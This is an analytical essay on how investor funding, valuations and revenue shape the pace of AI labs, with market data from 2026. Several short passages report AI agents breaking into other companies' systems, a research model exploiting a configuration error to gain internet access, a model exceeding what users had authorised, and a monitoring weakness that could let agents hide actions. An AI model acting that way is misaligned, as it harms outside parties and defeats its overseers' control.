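| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| Communication services companies in the S&P 500 | +2.79% |
| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday (business software) | between +4% and +7.4% |

That day, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds also passed 5% for the first time since 2023, traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate within two days, and oil rose above $105 a barrel after attacks in the Middle East. But higher interest rates usually hurt software companies as well as chipmakers, and these software companies' shares rose. The Standard reports that they had been falling because investors feared competition from AI companies, so a slower AI industry would be good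 news for them. Within the S&P 500, more shares rose than fell. Interest rates and oil may explain part of the overall decline, but they don't easily explain which companies gained and which lost.

*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) describes investors as separating companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. Nvidia's shares fell, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. David Wagner, a portfolio manager quoted by Xinhua's Chinese service, similarly said that slower growth in AI spending might hurt companies' earnings but would improve their free cash flow, which would support their valuations. Shareholders of the big technology companies apparently welcomed the prospect of less spending, which counts against a simple driver view in which shareholders always push for speed. Their reaction also fits the 10% fall in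 Alphabet's shares in October, when the company reported that it was burning cash.

OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price in September. The nearest substitute is the price of assets linked to them on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that stays open at weekends. Zhang reports in *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO！社区热议* that after the call to slow down, the assets linked to OpenAI fell 7% and those linked to Anthropic fell 2.8%. These prices moved before Monday's news about bonds and oil. Both companies had backed a slowdown, but only OpenAI had ruled out a listing that year, so the delayed listing may explain the difference of 4.2 percentage points. If so, the call itself lowered the price of each company's linked assets by about 3%. However, small markets like this are unreliable, and traders may have had more confidence in Anthropic.

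SoftBank's fall has the same ambiguity, because the company had invested heavily in OpenAI and would have to wait longer to sell shares on the stock market. Its lenders were calmer. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, published the day after the sell-off, that SoftBank had secured almost a fifth more than its $10 billion target in a loan to invest in OpenAI. SoftBank's shares are also volatile, which makes the September fall look less remarkable. They fell 30% in October and 14.48% on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's successful stock market debut, according to NDTV Profit's *SoftBank Dips 16% To Log Worst Day In Two Years*.

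### Whether investors believed it

A small fall in price could mean investors wouldn't mind a slowdown, or that they didn't expect one. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought investors need not object because neither company was saying it would stop using more computing power or training more models. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) discusses Amodei's essay alongside Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, which reached $517 billion in the 11 months to August.

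The size of a price change depends on how much more likely investors think an event has become and how much damage they think it would do. The 5.9% fall in the chip index could mean that investors saw a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of a slowdown that would cut the index by 59%, or a 59-point increase in the chance of one that would cut it by 10%. Prices alone can't show which. The index was still 57% higher than at the start of the year, so most investors evidently weren't preparing for the boom to end.

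Investors reacted far more strongly to the possibility of compulsory limits. On 5 November, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress and several governorships, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.56%, ten times as much as on 14 September. *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026) links the fall to fears of new regulation. About 40% of the data-centre capacity then planned in the United States was in states whose newly elected governors had promised to stop or pause construction, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *How Democrats' US midterm victory triggered a global tech stock rout*.

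This comparison suggests that investors didn't expect much from a voluntary slowdown. It is inexact because a ban on construction would hurt chipmakers and cloud companies even if labs trained new models as fast as before. The timing is also puzzling. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) reports that shares had risen the day after the election, when investors already knew who had won Congress. Investors seem to have taken another day to consider what the result meant for data centres.

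### Raising money after asking for a slowdown

Investors disagreed in September about whether the warnings would reduce demand for the companies' shares. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said buyers would demand a substantial discount if the safety claims were true, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned shares in both companies, saw "huge appetite to invest in the AI leaders". OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said slower releases wouldn't harm its revenue because "the amount of intelligence that's available in the world is massive". Gerstner and Friar both had an interest in keeping investors confident.

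The valuations under discussion over the next two months are a better guide. The table gives figures from Hürriyet Daily News, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

| Time in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
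|---|---|---|
| Last private round before September | $852 billion | $965 billion |
| Mid-September | At least $1.2 trillion, in talks | $2 trillion, possible target |
| Around the start of October | $1.4 trillion, sought by OpenAI | Up to $2 trillion, buyers' estimate |
| Late October | | $1.4–1.5 trillion, buyers' estimate |
| After 5 November | $1.25 trillion, agreed | $1.2–1.3 trillion, buyers' estimate |
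| 19 November | | About $1.5 trillion, at the offer price |

OpenAI raised its target valuation while it was showing the most restraint. Bloomberg reported the $1.4 trillion target on 29 September, when OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models, and one day after the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved a release. Investors agreed to a valuation of only $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had wanted to raise $30 billion or more, but received about $11 billion by 6 November and $15 billion by 12 November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The reported reasons were the fall in AI shares, worries about spending on infrastructure and possible obstacles to building data centres. None of them was that OpenAI had become too cautious, and its new valuation was 47% higher than in March.

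Buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value fell, as Palihapitiya predicted, but perhaps not when he expected. Three weeks after Amodei's essay, buyers still thought the company could be worth $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates after Anthropic briefed them on its finances in late October, and again after the sell-off on 5 November. Anthropic then sold its shares at $83, above its range of $70 to $78, and they closed 17% higher on the first day. The sale raised more than $107 billion, including a private placement, while the Nasdaq was down more than 11% from early October.

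The sale is strong evidence that a lab can call for a slowdown and still raise capital, but weaker evidence that investors approve of slowing down. The private placement went to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies that supply AI developers with chips or computing, all of which gain if Anthropic keeps buying. Index funds, which have to hold whatever is in their index, might buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors may also think a slowdown would help the leading labs. The Greek business site Newmoney cites a CNBC report that stricter safety standards could favour OpenAI and Anthropic, because smaller competitors might not be able to afford them.

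Customers may have been less relaxed. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges worried some young companies that use the two labs' models. A start-up that has promised its own investors a better product next year may depend on a lab to improve the model behind that product. If such customers would switch to a faster lab, restraint could reduce revenue even if shareholders were patient. That loss would come from competition for sales, which doesn't require anyone to invest in AGI. OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, but the mid-September pledge came too late to have much effect on that figure.

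### Pauses at labs with plenty of cash

The labs' pauses offer a test of the cushion view. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their agents broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy. In this kind of training, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

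OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered all further training of its most capable models and their internal use with tools. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the pause lasted 11 days in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

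OpenAI used those days for safety work. It had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted training. But OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

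The pauses fit the cushion view, but they were short enough that a lab with much less money could have managed them too. OpenAI's August and September pauses totaled 25 days. The company had enough liquid funds for more than two years, so it used less than 4% of that runway. A lab with six months of cash would have used about 14%, which is uncomfortable but survivable. OpenAI could also keep selling the models it had already released. We would learn more from a pause long enough for a lab to lose its lead or a year's growth.

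OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may have been more expensive. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its rival Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, and Newmoney had noted in September that Chinese companies showed few signs of slowing. A lab that always put speed first would have released the model with a warning. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and after a summer of accidents, a model that exceeded its authority could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away. A lab short of money might have held the model back for the same reasons.

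Some observers suspected that the labs were short of money and were using safety as an excuse. Zhang describes one reading in which the call for a slowdown prepared investors for lower spending, because slowing down for safety sounds better than admitting that the money is running out. Hindustan Times also reported in September that sceptics saw financial reasons for OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their listings. If they were right, scarce capital would have produced restraint, as the driver view predicts. But a shortage of money doesn't explain the training pauses well, because a lab has to pay for most of its chips whether or not it is training on them. The explanation would be more convincing if the labs had cancelled large computing contracts after September.

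### Incidents, a withdrawn pledge and safety ratings

The accidents that led to the pauses happened at well-funded labs. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted responsibility for that month's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and nine days later Anthropic disclosed attacks by its own agents. But only rich labs can run hundreds of highly capable agents at once, so they have more opportunities for this kind of accident. We also have no example of a poorer lab running the same models.

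Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is harder to reconcile with the cushion view. In 2023 the company had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in a new policy that took effect on 24 February, less than two weeks after it raised $30 billion. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead.

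Money was therefore plentiful when Anthropic gave up its commitment, and the new condition depends on its position in the race rather than its finances. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can stop and wait, but a lab that has fallen behind speeds up. The change supports the claim that rivalry weakens safety commitments. It doesn't settle where the rivalry comes from, because Anthropic's competitors included both investor-funded labs, OpenAI and xAI, and Google. A promise that a lab expects to break is also of little use, and Anthropic could argue that it had replaced such a promise with one it could keep.

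Comparing companies avoids relying on one lab's reasons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and how much they disclose. The table shows the overall grades in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025.

| Company | Grade | Main source of money at the time |
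|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Outside investors |
| OpenAI | C+ | Outside investors |
| Google DeepMind | C | Alphabet's profits |
| xAI | D | Elon Musk and outside investors |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | Outside investors, some of them state-backed |
| Meta | D | Advertising profits |
| DeepSeek | D | A hedge fund's profits |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Alibaba's profits |

Funding did not determine the safety grades, since two start-ups placed above Alphabet and Meta. Meta, which had some of the largest profits in the world, and xAI, which had raised many billions, both got a D, the same grade as DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. The two top start-ups were very well funded, but their founders said that safety was a main reason for starting a lab, so the founders' beliefs may explain the grades better than wealth does. Alibaba and Meta also show that a company can do without AGI investors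 and still get a poor grade.

The index measures published policies and disclosures more easily than conduct. A company can score badly because it publishes little, which may partly explain why the Chinese companies rank low. The grades came before Anthropic withdrew its pledge and before the 2026 accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-graded companies. The graders also applied their own standard instead of each lab's, so a low grade doesn't prove that a lab cut corners.

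This evidence comes from eight companies, two labs that paused and a few days of market turmoil, so a single different decision could change the conclusions. The events are also not independent, because the pauses, Amodei's essay and the shelved release all followed the same run of accidents in one summer. They are evidence of how two rich labs reacted to a single scare. We cannot observe how a lab with three months of cash would have reacted.

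Of these events, the shortfall in OpenAI's autumn funding came closest to a sudden shortage of capital. OpenAI got about half the money it wanted, partly because of an election that had nothing to do with the quality of its models. However, the election also made data centres harder to build, which could slow OpenAI down whatever its investors did. The company also had enough cash to continue as before, so any effect on its training runs or safety tests might not appear until 2027.

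## What lab valuations rest on: current revenue or expected AGI

If investors stopped believing in AGI, labs' valuations would fall by roughly the AGI premium, the part that ordinary AI products can't justify. The labs could then lose much of their funding if the premium is large, or keep raising money on the strength of their sales if it is small. Nobody can observe the premium directly, but simple arithmetic shows how much revenue a given valuation requires.

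### Splitting a price in two

When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, its investors valued it at $965 billion, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO* recalls. Suppose they wanted a return of 15% a year for five years. The company would have to be worth 965 × 1.15⁵, or about $1,941 billion, in 2031. If investors then valued it at 25 times its annual profit, as they might value a mature company, it would need a profit of about $78 billion. With a profit margin of 25%, that would take about $311 billion of revenue. In general:

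required revenue = price × (1 + yearly return)^years ÷ (profit multiple × margin)

Anthropic's run rate in May was $47 billion, so its revenue would have to grow by about 46% a year.

An investor can estimate the AGI premium by valuing the company on its ordinary products alone and subtracting that value from the price. Suppose a cautious investor expects better versions of today's coding tools and assistants to bring in $200 billion in 2031. With the same margin and multiple, the company would be worth $1.25 trillion that year, or $621 billion in May 2026 after discounting at 15% a year. The other $344 billion, 36% of the price, would be AGI premium. An investor could pay that premium without thinking AGI likely, because a 10% chance that AGI would make the company worth an extra $6.9 trillion in 2031 would be enough to justify it.

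The result depends heavily on the assumed margin and multiple. The table keeps the price, the return and the forecast of $200 billion fixed.

| Profit margin | Value as a multiple of profit | Revenue needed in 2031, $ billion | Growth needed per year | AGI premium, share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 863 | 79% | 77% |
| 15% | 25 | 518 | 62% | 61% |
| 25% | 15 | 518 | 62% | 61% |
| 25% | 25 | 311 | 46% | 36% |
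| 25% | 35 | 222 | 36% | 10% |
| 35% | 25 | 222 | 36% | 10% |
| 35% | 35 | 158 | 28% | None |

Two investors who agree about future sales can therefore disagree about whether they are paying for AGI. A 35% margin would be reasonable for a successful software company, but a lab spends far more on computing than most software companies do. The calculation also leaves out new shares. If Anthropic issued a fifth more shares over the five years to pay for computing, its revenue would have to be a fifth higher, at about $373 billion, to give the May investors their 15% return.

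### Is fast growth "ordinary"?

Labs' revenue has so far grown much faster than 46% a year. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It also notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year.

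Growth may already be slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to CNBC figures in Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. Yet even in the third quarter, the company grew as much as the May price required in a year. You and Bye consider whether the growth in 2026 was a temporary surge that began when coding agents became widely useful. OpenAI had a similar surge after it launched ChatGPT. Its revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024.

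You and Bye explain that growth might slow as companies mature, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% and finally to 20–30%. Suppose Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first year after May 2026, doubled in the second, grew by 50% in the third and then grew by 25% a year for two years. It would reach about $661 billion in 2031, and on the original assumptions the company would have been worth about $2 trillion in May 2026. Investors who bought shares at a $965 billion valuation would have got a bargain even without a premium for AGI.

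But if an AI company earned $661 billion a year, its AI would probably be doing much of the work of programmers, lawyers and analysts. According to You and Bye, further growth depends partly on whether AI can take on large projects or automate office work broadly. Those abilities are a large part of what most people mean by AGI, so a forecast for "ordinary" products may already assume most of the progress that the premium was supposed to measure.

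A stricter test is to estimate what a lab would be worth if AI stopped improving. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while, because many people and companies haven't yet adopted today's models. They add that if the two labs' combined revenue passed $300 billion in the next year and progress then stopped, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. This supports a high value for the AI industry as a whole, but less so for any one lab, because competitors would catch up and prices would fall.

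### Have revenue multiples fallen?

If current revenue were replacing expected AGI as the basis for lab valuations, investors should be paying less for each dollar of revenue over time. The table divides each lab's valuation by its annualized revenue, or run rate. Asterisks mark figures from press reports or outside estimates. The November run rates are third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Lab and date | Valuation, $ billion | Run rate, $ billion | Revenue multiple |
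|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 500* | 13* (August) | 38 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 852 | 25* | 34 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 1,250* | 40* | 31 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | 183 | 5 | 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 380 | 14 | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 965 | 47 | 21 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 2,000* | 65* (July) | 31 |
| Anthropic, November 2026, at the offer price | 1,500 | 68 | 22 |

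Both labs' valuation-to-revenue multiples are lower than in 2025, but Anthropic's rose by half between May and August, when investors talked of investing at a $2 trillion valuation, and was slightly higher at the November share sale than in May. OpenAI's November multiple is probably too high, because its revenue was growing quickly, so its run rate at the end of the quarter would have been above $40 billion.

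The choice of revenue figure and share count can change a valuation multiple more than the market does. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) divides the $2 trillion valuation by Anthropic's May run rate and gets 42.6, while the July run rate gives 31. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares and $1.5 trillion including shares its employees could still receive, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The $1.1 trillion valuation gives a multiple of 16.

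The two labs also count sales through cloud companies differently. You and Bye explain that Anthropic books the full amount the customer pays, while OpenAI books only its own share. According to Reuters figures in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. If the cloud companies kept a fifth of those sales and Anthropic excluded that fifth from its revenue, its revenue multiple in November would be 24 instead of 22.

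Investors' expectations can stay high even when the multiple falls. Assuming a 15% annual return, a 25% profit margin and a valuation of 25 times profit, Anthropic's revenue had to reach $122 billion in five years to justify the February price. By the third quarter, revenue was already more than half that, so investors who bought in February may not need AGI to earn their return. But those who paid the offer price in November need revenue to reach $483 billion. It would have to grow 48% a year, almost as fast as the 54% that the February price required, from a base nearly five times as large.

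Investors can't measure the premium precisely even when the shares trade every day. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which valued the company at around $2 trillion (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company lost about $260 billion in value in a few hours, three quarters of the entire premium in the cautious investor's estimate for May.

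### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. The company states on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI. Buyers of its shares therefore can't assume that it will always develop AI at the most profitable speed.

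Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the company still had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, of which $72.4 billion came mainly from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, so they become more valuable when the shares do. Anthropic records that increase as a loss even though it pays no cash, so most of the loss resulted from investors' optimism.

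Anthropic's operating result, which excludes those changes, was close to zero, with a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The company blames the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long ones, and on $2 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Paying extra for immediate computing could be a sign of racing, but a company would also do it if it lacked the chips to serve its customers.

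Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. It owes $69.8 billion of this within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that pace. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* adds that the total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic might have to pay under agreements without fixed amounts. The company can't easily reduce this spending if it changes its plans. About 80% of the $518 billion in commitments it disclosed in October were under contracts that it couldn't cancel or had to pay for whether or not it used the computers, according to 24 Chasa.

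Anthropic has plenty of time before these commitments could threaten its survival. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised $107.3 billion from the share sale and private placement. Even with no revenue, it could pay the next year's commitments more than three times over. To pay the full $895 billion, it would need many years of much higher sales.

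Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that its growth rate "may not be sustainable". The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports the filing's warning that customers may spend less, or switch to cheaper or open models. Such warnings are weak evidence of what managers expect, because companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public, as Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

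The company's plans for automating AI research are better evidence of what investors are paying for. thezvi sees "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan, and writes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In the November amendment, Anthropic adds that it may "imminently meet" its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warns that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned with human intentions "may decline". Investors who accept this plan are paying for a company that intends to automate its own research as well as for today's sales, although some may simply expect the automation to lower its costs.

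Anthropic tells investors that slowing down alone could hurt its business. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes its warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But the company was willing to make a small delay alone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic also disclosed that it had recently delayed training a new base model by more than a month to protect it better against theft.

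### Can both labs be worth their price?

Research Affiliates, an American investment firm, uses the term "big market delusion" for cases in which investors value each company in a promising new market as if it would be a winner. Each valuation can look reasonable alone, but together they require more revenue than the market can provide. Investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined $2.75 trillion in November. Assuming the same return, margin and profit multiple as before, the two labs would need about $885 billion of combined revenue in 2031 to justify that valuation. An estimate cited by You and Bye had the whole generative AI market approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, and Google, Meta and the Chinese labs also want a large share of the future market.

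Competition can prevent a lab from charging anything near the value of the work it automates. This weakens the optimistic reply that $885 billion is only about 2% of the $40 trillion at which Anthropic values knowledge work. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026. In the same article, Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan argues that total spending could withstand even a 90% price cut if usage kept growing at its current pace. He may be right about the industry, but an individual lab needs the additional customers to choose its models.

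So far, many customers have paid more for the best models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, cheap open models handled over half of text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending.

The International Monetary Fund worries that if AI earned less than investors expect, share prices could fall, debts could become harder to repay and promised revenue might never arrive, all at the same time. Amazon and Google are especially exposed because they own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing and resell its models. If the sceptics are right about prices, investors have been funding the labs on better terms than ordinary sales would justify. Labs could then buy more computing than they otherwise could, which would support the driver view's claim about speed even if the investors lost money.

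### Would competing for revenue be calmer?

Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor quoted by Moran, thinks the industry may be moving from buying computing "at any cost" to being judged by investors on results. There are good reasons to hope that a race judged on results would be gentler. A business that builds its work around an AI model needs the model to be reliable, and may drop it after a serious failure. Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year, so keeping them happy is very profitable. A company that can point to sales has less need to impress investors with promises about AGI.

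Revenue can also make a lab more independent. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. An important customer wanted fewer restrictions, so the prospect of sales gave Anthropic a reason to loosen them. But Anthropic had many other customers and could afford to refuse. After the share sale, Dario Amodei said that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, and that its stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve", according to Hindustan Times.

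Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, objects that outsiders can't check the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. The blog also points out that Anthropic kept releasing new products, including two models ten days before the listing. Anthropic therefore delayed work that would have brought in revenue later without interrupting the releases that bring it in now.

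Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had lost more from an earlier delay. The company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and, he wrote, probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that steps like this required substantial sacrifices, but also lists the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

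That comment also describes how Anthropic earns its money. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and cites Epoch's estimate that open models are about four months behind closed ones. A lab that stopped releasing better models would soon be selling something customers could get elsewhere for less. The slow third quarter may have been an early example. thezvi attributes it largely to Anthropic's models being less impressive than its competitors' for a time, though seasonal demand may also have contributed. He expected growth to recover because Anthropic had since released Opus 5.5, which he considered the best model available.

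The computing contracts make delay more costly. If Anthropic postponed its next models by three months and its revenue stayed at $17 billion for a quarter instead of growing by another 47%, it would lose about $8 billion of revenue. That is roughly 3% of the cash it had after the listing, so it could easily survive one such delay. But its commitments in the same quarter would average about $17.5 billion, more than all its revenue, before it paid any staff. From December, SpaceXAI alone expects about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A company that signed these contracts on the assumption of rapid growth can't slow down for a year or two without using up much of its cash.

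Patient investors who believe in AGI could let a lab delay longer than revenue does. Safe Superintelligence had nothing on sale, so it had no customers to lose by waiting, whereas a lab that depends on sales has to keep its customers from month to month. In a loop that You and Bye describe, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing and so for better AI. A lab in this loop could keep racing after its AGI investors had left, as the financing view predicts.

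A lab would lose much more revenue by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with all the others. If every leading lab paused, customers couldn't leave for a better model, and sales would probably continue to grow as more businesses adopted existing models. But if developers of open models did not join the pause, they could catch up in about four months, and the leading labs would then have to cut prices or start training again.
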